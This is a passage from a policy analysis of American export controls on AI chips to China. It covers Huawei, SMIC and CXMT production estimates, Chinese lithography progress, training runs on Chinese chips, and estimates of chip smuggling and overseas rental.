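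Mallaby raises the more recent case of Huawei's phones. American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its phone business nearly collapsed. The business recovered with slower domestic chips, partly by sending photographs to a data center for editing. McGuire replies that phone chips are much smaller and easier to make than AI chips, and that a phone only has to be good enough. The point about size seems right. Whether a less capable AI model is also good enough depends on its use. A holdout that wants to sell the world's best model needs to be near the frontier, but one that wants a model capable of serious cyberattacks may not need to be.

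### What a delay could be worth

A more modest case for denial is that it can buy time before China gets its own supply chain. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants to pair them with investment in innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that the controls "have bought us some time" and that the question is how to use it, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

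Amodei belongs partly in this group. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. On this view, a temporary delay could be long enough. An unnamed head of a major AI company similarly told Mallaby that three or four years would be enough, even if the controls leaked.

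The value of a delay therefore depends on when very powerful AI arrives. The International Center for Law and Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* points out that if major advances take longer, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and sped up China's independence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* states the same condition in its title. AI has since progressed fast enough to favor Amodei's side.

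Amodei would use some of the time gained to work on safety. If the United States were two years ahead, he told Schneider, it could take six months to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. Denial gives "a larger buffer" for this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current safety proposals would set the United States back only 1% to 2% in the race, starting from about a tenfold advantage in compute. If so, even a small lead could be enough to absorb the delay.

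An agreement to limit AI would use up the lead much faster. If members advance at a fraction *f* of the holdout's speed, and the holdout needs *L* months to reach their present level, their lead lasts *L* / (1 − *f*) months. A two-year lead would last four years if members advanced at half the holdout's speed, and two years if they stopped. But Mallaby put the actual lead at three to six months in early 2026, and it would last only that long if members stopped. Anthropic thinks stricter controls and less distillation (training on the outputs of American models) could widen the lead to 12 to 24 months.

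Delay counts as restraint only if something changes before it runs out. A larger American lead is not enough, since China would still reach the same dangerous capabilities later. Members of the agreement could use the time to build defenses that still work when China catches up. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Members could also develop better ways to verify an agreement or to disable chips remotely.

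The other good use is negotiation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and membership would become steadily more attractive. Anthropic likewise thinks safety talks with China are most promising when the United States has a large lead.

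Mallaby objects that a country treated as the enemy won't help control AI elsewhere. He thinks Washington might have recruited China in 2022 to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answers that Chinese officials regard arms control as a trick that helped America win the Cold War, and would not have cooperated in good faith. But he also recalls that Washington and Moscow, despite their rivalry, quietly cooperated on locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Denial can probably coexist with some cooperation, but it is much less clear that denial makes a major power more willing to accept limits on its own AI.

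### What would prove each side wrong

The claim that denial can keep China far behind makes fairly specific predictions. It would be in trouble if any of these happened:

- Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power rises for several years without foreign dies or memory.
- Smuggled, rented and licensed chips give Chinese developers far more compute than Chinese factories do, and suppliers cannot stop it.
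- The suppliers stop acting together. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or never, while Chinese firms stocked up on machines.
- Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones even after suppliers close the main leaks.

The last test matters because Chinese models have already stayed close. McGuire and Anthropic attribute this largely to loopholes and distillation. That is plausible, but as long as some leak remains, the same explanation could be used to excuse any result. The American rule of November 2026 should make the test fairer. It restricts remote access and, according to Morrison Foerster, leaves chip factories fewer ways to clear advanced chips from designers without approval, which may prevent a repeat of TSMC's production for Huawei. If these routes are mostly shut and Chinese developers remain just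 as close by 2028, compute matters less than McGuire thinks.

The case for delay would fail if denial made China self-sufficient sooner than it would otherwise have been, or if earlier supplier cartels gained too little time against large states to be useful. It would also fail if members of the agreement spent the time racing one another, or if years of denial left China less willing to sign. China's eventual self-sufficiency would not refute it, since people who want to buy time already expect that. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to give the United States more time.

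## Whether China's factories can replace imported chips

Chinese designers already supply about half of the AI chips sold in China. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 of them, a 28% share, and smaller Chinese designers had at least another 19%. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) takes these figures from the market research firm IDC.

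A chip with a Chinese brand can contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The effect of supplier denial depends on how many chips China could make without such parts. The estimates in Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap imply about a million for 2026, three-quarters of them with slow memory.

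### How Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips

Epoch AI starts with memory, because it thinks HBM limits how many good chips Huawei can finish. For chips with Chinese HBM, the calculation is roughly:

computing power = usable HBM × Huawei's share ÷ HBM per chip × speed of one chip relative to an H100

The amount of HBM comes mainly from SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT, in which the company's output reaches 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds a tenth as much. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's in 2026, with its share of CXMT's falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Each of the 2026 chips carries 96 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI does a similar calculation for Nvidia, assuming it gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.

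Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes CXMT reaches each forecast rate only at the end of the year. These two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, because most of the new capacity arrives too late to produce chips that year.

In practice Huawei also has other memory. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

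| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower conventional memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from earlier years | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

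The last column uses rated speeds to convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Each 950 counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8 of one. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents.

On these numbers, 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, mostly from the stockpile that is running out. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14%. The other 43% comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed around the memory it could get. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it suits reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte of data, but is much less useful for generating text.

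The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of restricted HBM, and converted that revenue into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Without any smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026, Huawei's total would fall by a little under a fifth. The rest of the estimate looks fairly solid. The Wall Street Journal reported the same total of 1.5 million, based on Huawei's own expectations, and even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

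### From scarce memory to weaker chips

If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would produce about 1/200 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1/100 as much in 2028. Epoch AI breaks this gap into two factors, which are how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power its chips get from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia relative to Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
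| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

CXMT narrows the memory gap by adding wafers and wasting fewer of them, but the gap in chip performance grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. As a result, extra memory would help Huawei less in 2028 than it would today. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

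The ninefold figure is uncertain because it depends on the Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not finished designing. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, while press reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, so Huawei will probably be somewhat closer to Nvidia in serving users than in training.

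In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, all Chinese memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Huawei would remain far behind even if Nvidia's output did not grow after 2028. The calculation is rough and depends on a Huawei chip with no published specifications.

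In absolute terms, however, twelve million H100-equivalents is a large amount, about 14 times Huawei's entire output for 2026 and more than half of Nvidia's output that year. Even if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would grow about eightfold from 2026 to 2028, to just under a million H100-equivalents. The forecast therefore gives no reason to expect that China will stay below a fixed level unless suppliers tighten their controls on the machines that Chinese factories are still buying.

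### How SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips without EUV

Lithography machines can print only down to a certain size, and the limit depends on the light and the lens:

smallest line = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the lens collects, and *k* is a factor that engineers can reduce to just over 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lets them print lines about 38 nanometers wide. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so they can print lines as narrow as about 13 nanometers even with a smaller aperture of 0.33.

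The densest wires in a 7-nanometer-class chip are about 20 nanometers wide, despite the name. SMIC makes them by multipatterning. It can split one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and print them in turn, each in the gaps left by the last. Or it can print wide lines, coat their sides with a thin film, remove the lines and use the remaining film as a finer template. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines can do this for 7-nanometer chips and probably for smaller ones, and that ASML could still ship these machines to China, even to some SMIC sites. A 5-nanometer-class chip needs more of these steps.

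Every extra pass takes time and has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometers. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, and expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

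The larger cost is in yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially with the size of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI uses one of Huawei's phone processors, a 137-square-millimeter die, to illustrate how the share of working dies falls as they get larger. If 70% of those processors worked, only about 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect rate. The same calculation gives 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 square millimeters, and 35% for the 950's, which are about 400. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC, even though that reduced the 950's rated processing power.

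In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on top of another, fitting two layers of coarse transistors where one was before. It calls this LogicFolding and hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. A stack works only if both dies do, so about half the stacks made from the phone processors above would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimeter dies. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one. Stacking matters for denial because it raises density without finer lithography, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that join the dies. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year.

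### Whether SMIC or memory is the limit

Some dispute that memory is what holds Chinese chipmakers back. Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026).

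A rough calculation suggests that Huawei's chips need only a small part of that capacity. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. At the defect rate above, about 50 would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the 2026 estimate would then take about 43,000 wafers, before any losses in packaging. That is less than one month's production at the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month. With twice as many defects, the chips would take less than three months' production.

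The shortage at SMIC therefore seems to come mostly from how it allocates wafers. Phone processors are small and waste less silicon, so SMIC has a commercial reason to prefer them, though Beijing could overrule that preference. Smaller designers may still face a real shortage of logic dies, and the American rule of November 2026 will probably make it worse by pushing them toward Chinese factories. Biren, one of these designers, says it has already replaced its foreign manufacturing and packaging, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*.

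SMIC is also expanding. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to raise 7- and 5-nanometer production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach half a million by 2030. The plan implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of Patel and colleagues' estimate, so outsiders don't know SMIC's present capacity very well. Huawei is adding two factories.

### China's own lithography machines

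In July 2026, China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the older kind of lithography machine that SMIC uses for multipatterning. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as limited commercial deployment. If the machines work reliably, SMIC could keep making 7-nanometer chips after a complete cutoff of foreign machines. But turning a prototype that prints one good wafer into a machine that prints thousands a day takes much more work, and factories usually test new equipment for a long time before relying on it.

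EUV machines are much harder to build. TrendForce (2025) relays a Reuters report that Chinese engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 with parts from older ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by the end of that year. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, precision mirrors are one of the main obstacles because only the German company Zeiss can currently make them well enough.

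In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. The source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. How many wafers a machine can expose per hour depends heavily on this power, so a machine with a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a factory. The company expects to bring the source to market in three to five years.

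Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He recalls that China announced a less advanced lithography machine some years ago, and he has not heard of any factory using it in mass production.

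These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a prototype can make a working chip years before production is profitable. ASML shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time, partly because some of them used to work for ASML. A reasonable guess is that China will make a few working chips with EUV around 2030 and useful volumes in the mid-2030s. Until then, it will have to rely on multipatterning, stacking and larger numbers of chips for AI.

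### CXMT's memory

CXMT is trying to make HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. In August 2026, Yim of Reuters relayed a report that CXMT was producing small quantities and planned to expand in 2027. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that by October its yield was only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore needs at least twice as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

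This yield, though low, is slightly better than forecast. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated in June that 35% of CXMT's memory dies for HBM3 worked and that 70% of the stacks made from good dies survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. They expected a lower yield for HBM3E. Chinese firms are also developing their own machines for assembling the stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026).

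CXMT's rapid revenue growth is weak evidence about its progress in HBM. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), up 613% from a year earlier. Its gross margin reached 85% in the first half, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Nearly all of what CXMT sells is ordinary memory for phones, computers and servers, which the AI boom has made scarce everywhere. Wang and colleagues found that in the first quarter its average price rose by about 57%, while its memory shipments rose by only 11%. Its production cost per bit was still more than 30% above that of its three larger rivals.

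The boom in ordinary memory gives CXMT a reason to make less HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. Wang and colleagues expect HBM to take up only about 30,000 of CXMT's 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and the company's listing prospectus does not mention HBM. The Chinese state holds well over 30% of CXMT and could order it to switch. If CXMT had the tools, moving 30% of its wafers to HBM would bring its HBM production to the level forecasters expect at the end of 2028.

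CXMT can afford to expand. It made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of the year, according to Reuters (2026), more than twice the 29.5 billion it planned to raise from its listing. But it warned investors that further foreign restrictions could disrupt its supply chain, which suggests that it still depends on imported equipment.

For now, Chinese chip designers are short of memory. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 because of memory costs, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

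### Models trained on Chinese chips

For some time, the best-known attempt to train a large model on Chinese chips was a failure. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Immature software hurts training more than it hurts serving users, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and one faulty chip or software error can stop thousands of others.

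Several Chinese developers have since completed large runs. 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, a story in the South Korean outlet iNews24, lists three:

- In June 2026 Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, finished training its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.
- China Telecom trained Xing 4.1 Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's own AI software. By fitting the model and training system to the chips, it raised training speed by 15% to 30%.
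- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, completed the main stage of training for its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips.

By rated speed, the China Telecom cluster equals about 6,500 H100s. If it achieved 40% of that speed, which may be optimistic given Huawei's software, it could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Meituan cluster was probably larger, but its computing power is harder to estimate. If its chips were half as fast as an H100, it could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, close to the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

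These cases are good evidence that Chinese engineers can now keep large clusters of Chinese chips running well enough to train a model, but weaker evidence that China can do without foreign suppliers. The iNews24 story relies on the state-run Global Times, which has reason to stress self-reliance, and gives no run lengths or FLOP totals. The teardown found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, so China Telecom's cluster may have run largely on parts that suppliers have since stopped selling. The 950DT, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, is a better test because it can use Chinese HBM.

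DeepSeek has also returned to Huawei, at least for serving users. It optimized its April 2026 model, V4, for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent then placed orders with Huawei, and Tom's Hardware expects demand for 950PR chips to exceed Huawei's planned supply of 750,000. Such cooperation could improve Huawei's software fairly quickly, as close work with leading developers did for Nvidia.

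Chinese developers are still short of chips. 정 quotes Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, as saying in December 2026 that lack of computing power was the biggest constraint on its M4 model, which he scored 50 out of 100. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations because it could not get enough chips.

### Whether the controls sped up the industry

The case for buying time is weaker if the controls sped up China's chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that American policy has "largely backfired". His company wants to sell to China, but his claim has some merit, because customers who turn to Huawei both give it money and find the faults in its software. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

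Both Washington and Beijing are protecting Huawei's market. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. The H200s that Washington licensed for sale had to stay inside China, so the two sets of rules conflicted and the orders got stuck at customs. Even without American controls, Beijing might have reserved part of the market for Chinese chips.

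Chinese spending on chipmaking rose after October 2022. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment went from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making the company the world's fourth-largest buyer. Much of this money went to foreign equipment makers, so it is better evidence of how much Huawei wanted its own factories than of how independent they are. China's national chip fund (the "Big Fund") raised about 344 billion yuan in May 2024 and put $2 billion into CXMT.

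China's campaign to replace imported chips is much older than the controls. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, and its third round, in 2024, was the largest. Wang and colleagues describe how the city of Hefei paid for 80% of the first phase of CXMT's project in 2016 and kept funding the company through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT built its first products on patents and engineers from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Huawei had been recruiting ASML's engineers since at least 2020, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

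October 2022 is also a poor dividing line. Washington began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales in 2018, as TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* notes, and it cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Some of China's effort to replace imported chips before October 2022 was therefore already a response to American pressure. Comparing spending before and after that date would miss this earlier response and understate the effect of the controls. It would also attribute growth from the AI boom to the controls, which would overstate their effect.

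Studies of individual companies can do somewhat better, because researchers can compare how much firms changed after a new rule, depending on whether they had relied on the restricted American goods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research of this general kind, which found that restrictions appear to have spurred Chinese firms to replace foreign technology.

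A study that compares Chinese firms affected by controls with unaffected ones can show that the affected firms changed suppliers, did more research or filed more patents, but it can't easily show what happened to the industry as a whole. If Beijing responds to a new control by subsidizing every chip company, both groups grow and the comparison misses the subsidy's effect. Patents don't measure yield, and a secret EUV laboratory won't appear in the data. The comparison also can't show how many chips China would have made if it could still buy EUV machines.

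Jin and colleagues' own results illustrate the difficulty, although they study software developers, not chipmakers. Around major American policy events, developers made 0.143 more copies per week of a typical open language-model project associated with China, and 0.012 more of a typical American one. The difference of 0.131 is consistent with controls pushing Chinese developers toward technology that nobody can take away. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and its effect on Chinese developers may have differed from its effect on American ones, so the study does not establish what caused the difference.

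The answer probably differs by type of control. Controls on finished chips gave Chinese designers more customers and very likely sped up their progress. Controls on EUV machines and HBM deprived those designers of things they needed, and their effect on output so far seems larger. Patel and colleagues estimate that enough memory alone would have let Huawei make several times as many chips in 2026 as it is now making. If so, blocking machines and memory while selling finished chips would help China's chip industry least, though it would give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime.

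China's push toward self-reliance would also be hard to undo now. Industry observers in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) call the country's switch to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. One would expect this claim from Global Times, but it is plausible because Beijing has seen how quickly American rules can change in either direction. An agreement that began denying chips to China in 2027 would therefore add fairly little to China's reasons to build its own.

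## How much computing power gets around the controls

Chinese developers use American chips as well as Chinese ones, either smuggled into the country or rented in data centers abroad. They also train their models on the outputs of stronger American models. By the best estimates, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and Chinese firms were on course to rent about a million abroad by the end of 2026. By comparison, Huawei's total output for 2026 is about 880,000.

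### How smuggled chips reach China

Most smuggled chips begin as legal purchases. A front company buys servers from an American supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the servers on to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this route in four cases that American prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. One alleged front was nominally a real estate company in Tampa, Florida.

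Traders sell restricted chips fairly openly inside China, because doing so is legal there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counted 132 online listings for these chips. Sellers told journalists that they use foreign shell companies and label shipments as tea or toys.

A few large schemes probably matter more than many small sellers. Prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, but the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. Federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

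### Estimating what nobody reports

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from both ends of this route. On the export side, it starts with indictments and press investigations, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these come from the Supermicro case and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI lowers this count because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it because most smuggling goes unnoticed.

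A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumption matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, and take 20% off the total for inaccurate reporting. That leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total then depends on what share of all smuggling these cases represent:

| Share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
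| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 on the export side, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the share of smuggling that is detected explains most of the uncertainty. The middle value for that share, 25%, comes partly from comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud and is little more than an educated guess.

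On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of 700,000 for both years together. Combining the two methods gives the overall estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

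Other analysts' estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended its estimate to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The medians don't add up exactly because the distributions are lopsided.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
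| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS, and all of them draw on the same few press investigations.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or perhaps twice as much computing power in newer chips. A gap this large in one product fits the other evidence well, although two countries' trade records can differ for innocent reasons, such as when one counts where goods were made and the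 other where they went next.

SemiAnalysis has a higher figure, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips having reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each H100 draws 1,400 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is about 1.1 million H100s. This total is well within Epoch AI's range and probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

Public records alone reveal very little of the chip trade that gets around the controls. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. These cases prove that the trade exists but are far too small to support a good estimate of its size.

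Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so smuggling does little to close China's gap with the United States. Smuggling matters far more if the goal is to keep China below a fixed level of computing power. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is enough for ten simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If enforcement had stopped 90% of the median amount, the rest would still have been enough for two such runs.

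### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's records of the company's sites showed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100, and have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not recorded. Epoch AI therefore estimates that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

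The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026. In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members in a closed interview, then testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee.

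Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has admitted that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators on December 3 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He said that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and that he learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. He has not admitted that it did, and he said in his prepared statement for the House interview on December 1 that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), Huang had agreed under oath by the end of that day that some Nvidia chips had gone to China.

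The other claims are allegations. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips, and American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, Beijing calls the spying claims baseless, and Jensen Huang says he doesn't believe she is an agent. The Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their joint statement of November 16. Singapore's government has confirmed only that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

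Whatever happened to the missing chips, the Megaspeed case shows why smuggling is hard to spot. The company also had a legal business renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so a large order looked normal. CNAS had described the general method in 2025, in which smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy openly from server makers, and re-export some of the chips.

### Making smuggling harder

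CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. One way is to time the chip's signed reply to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometers away. The US government could require regular proofs as a condition of export. A smuggled chip would keep working but stop sending proofs, so investigators would know which chip was missing and who had bought it.

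Among the more ordinary remedies, CNAS suggests that exporters notify BIS, the American licensing agency, whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and that whistleblowers get a share of the fines. It also supports raising the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spends each year enforcing all its export controls. More money would probably help against the largest schemes, which involve thousands of servers and leave a paper trail, but small shipments would be harder to stop.

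### Renting chips abroad

Renting computing power was simpler than smuggling chips because it was generally legal until November 2026. TechSpot reported that a data center executive in Singapore called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules.

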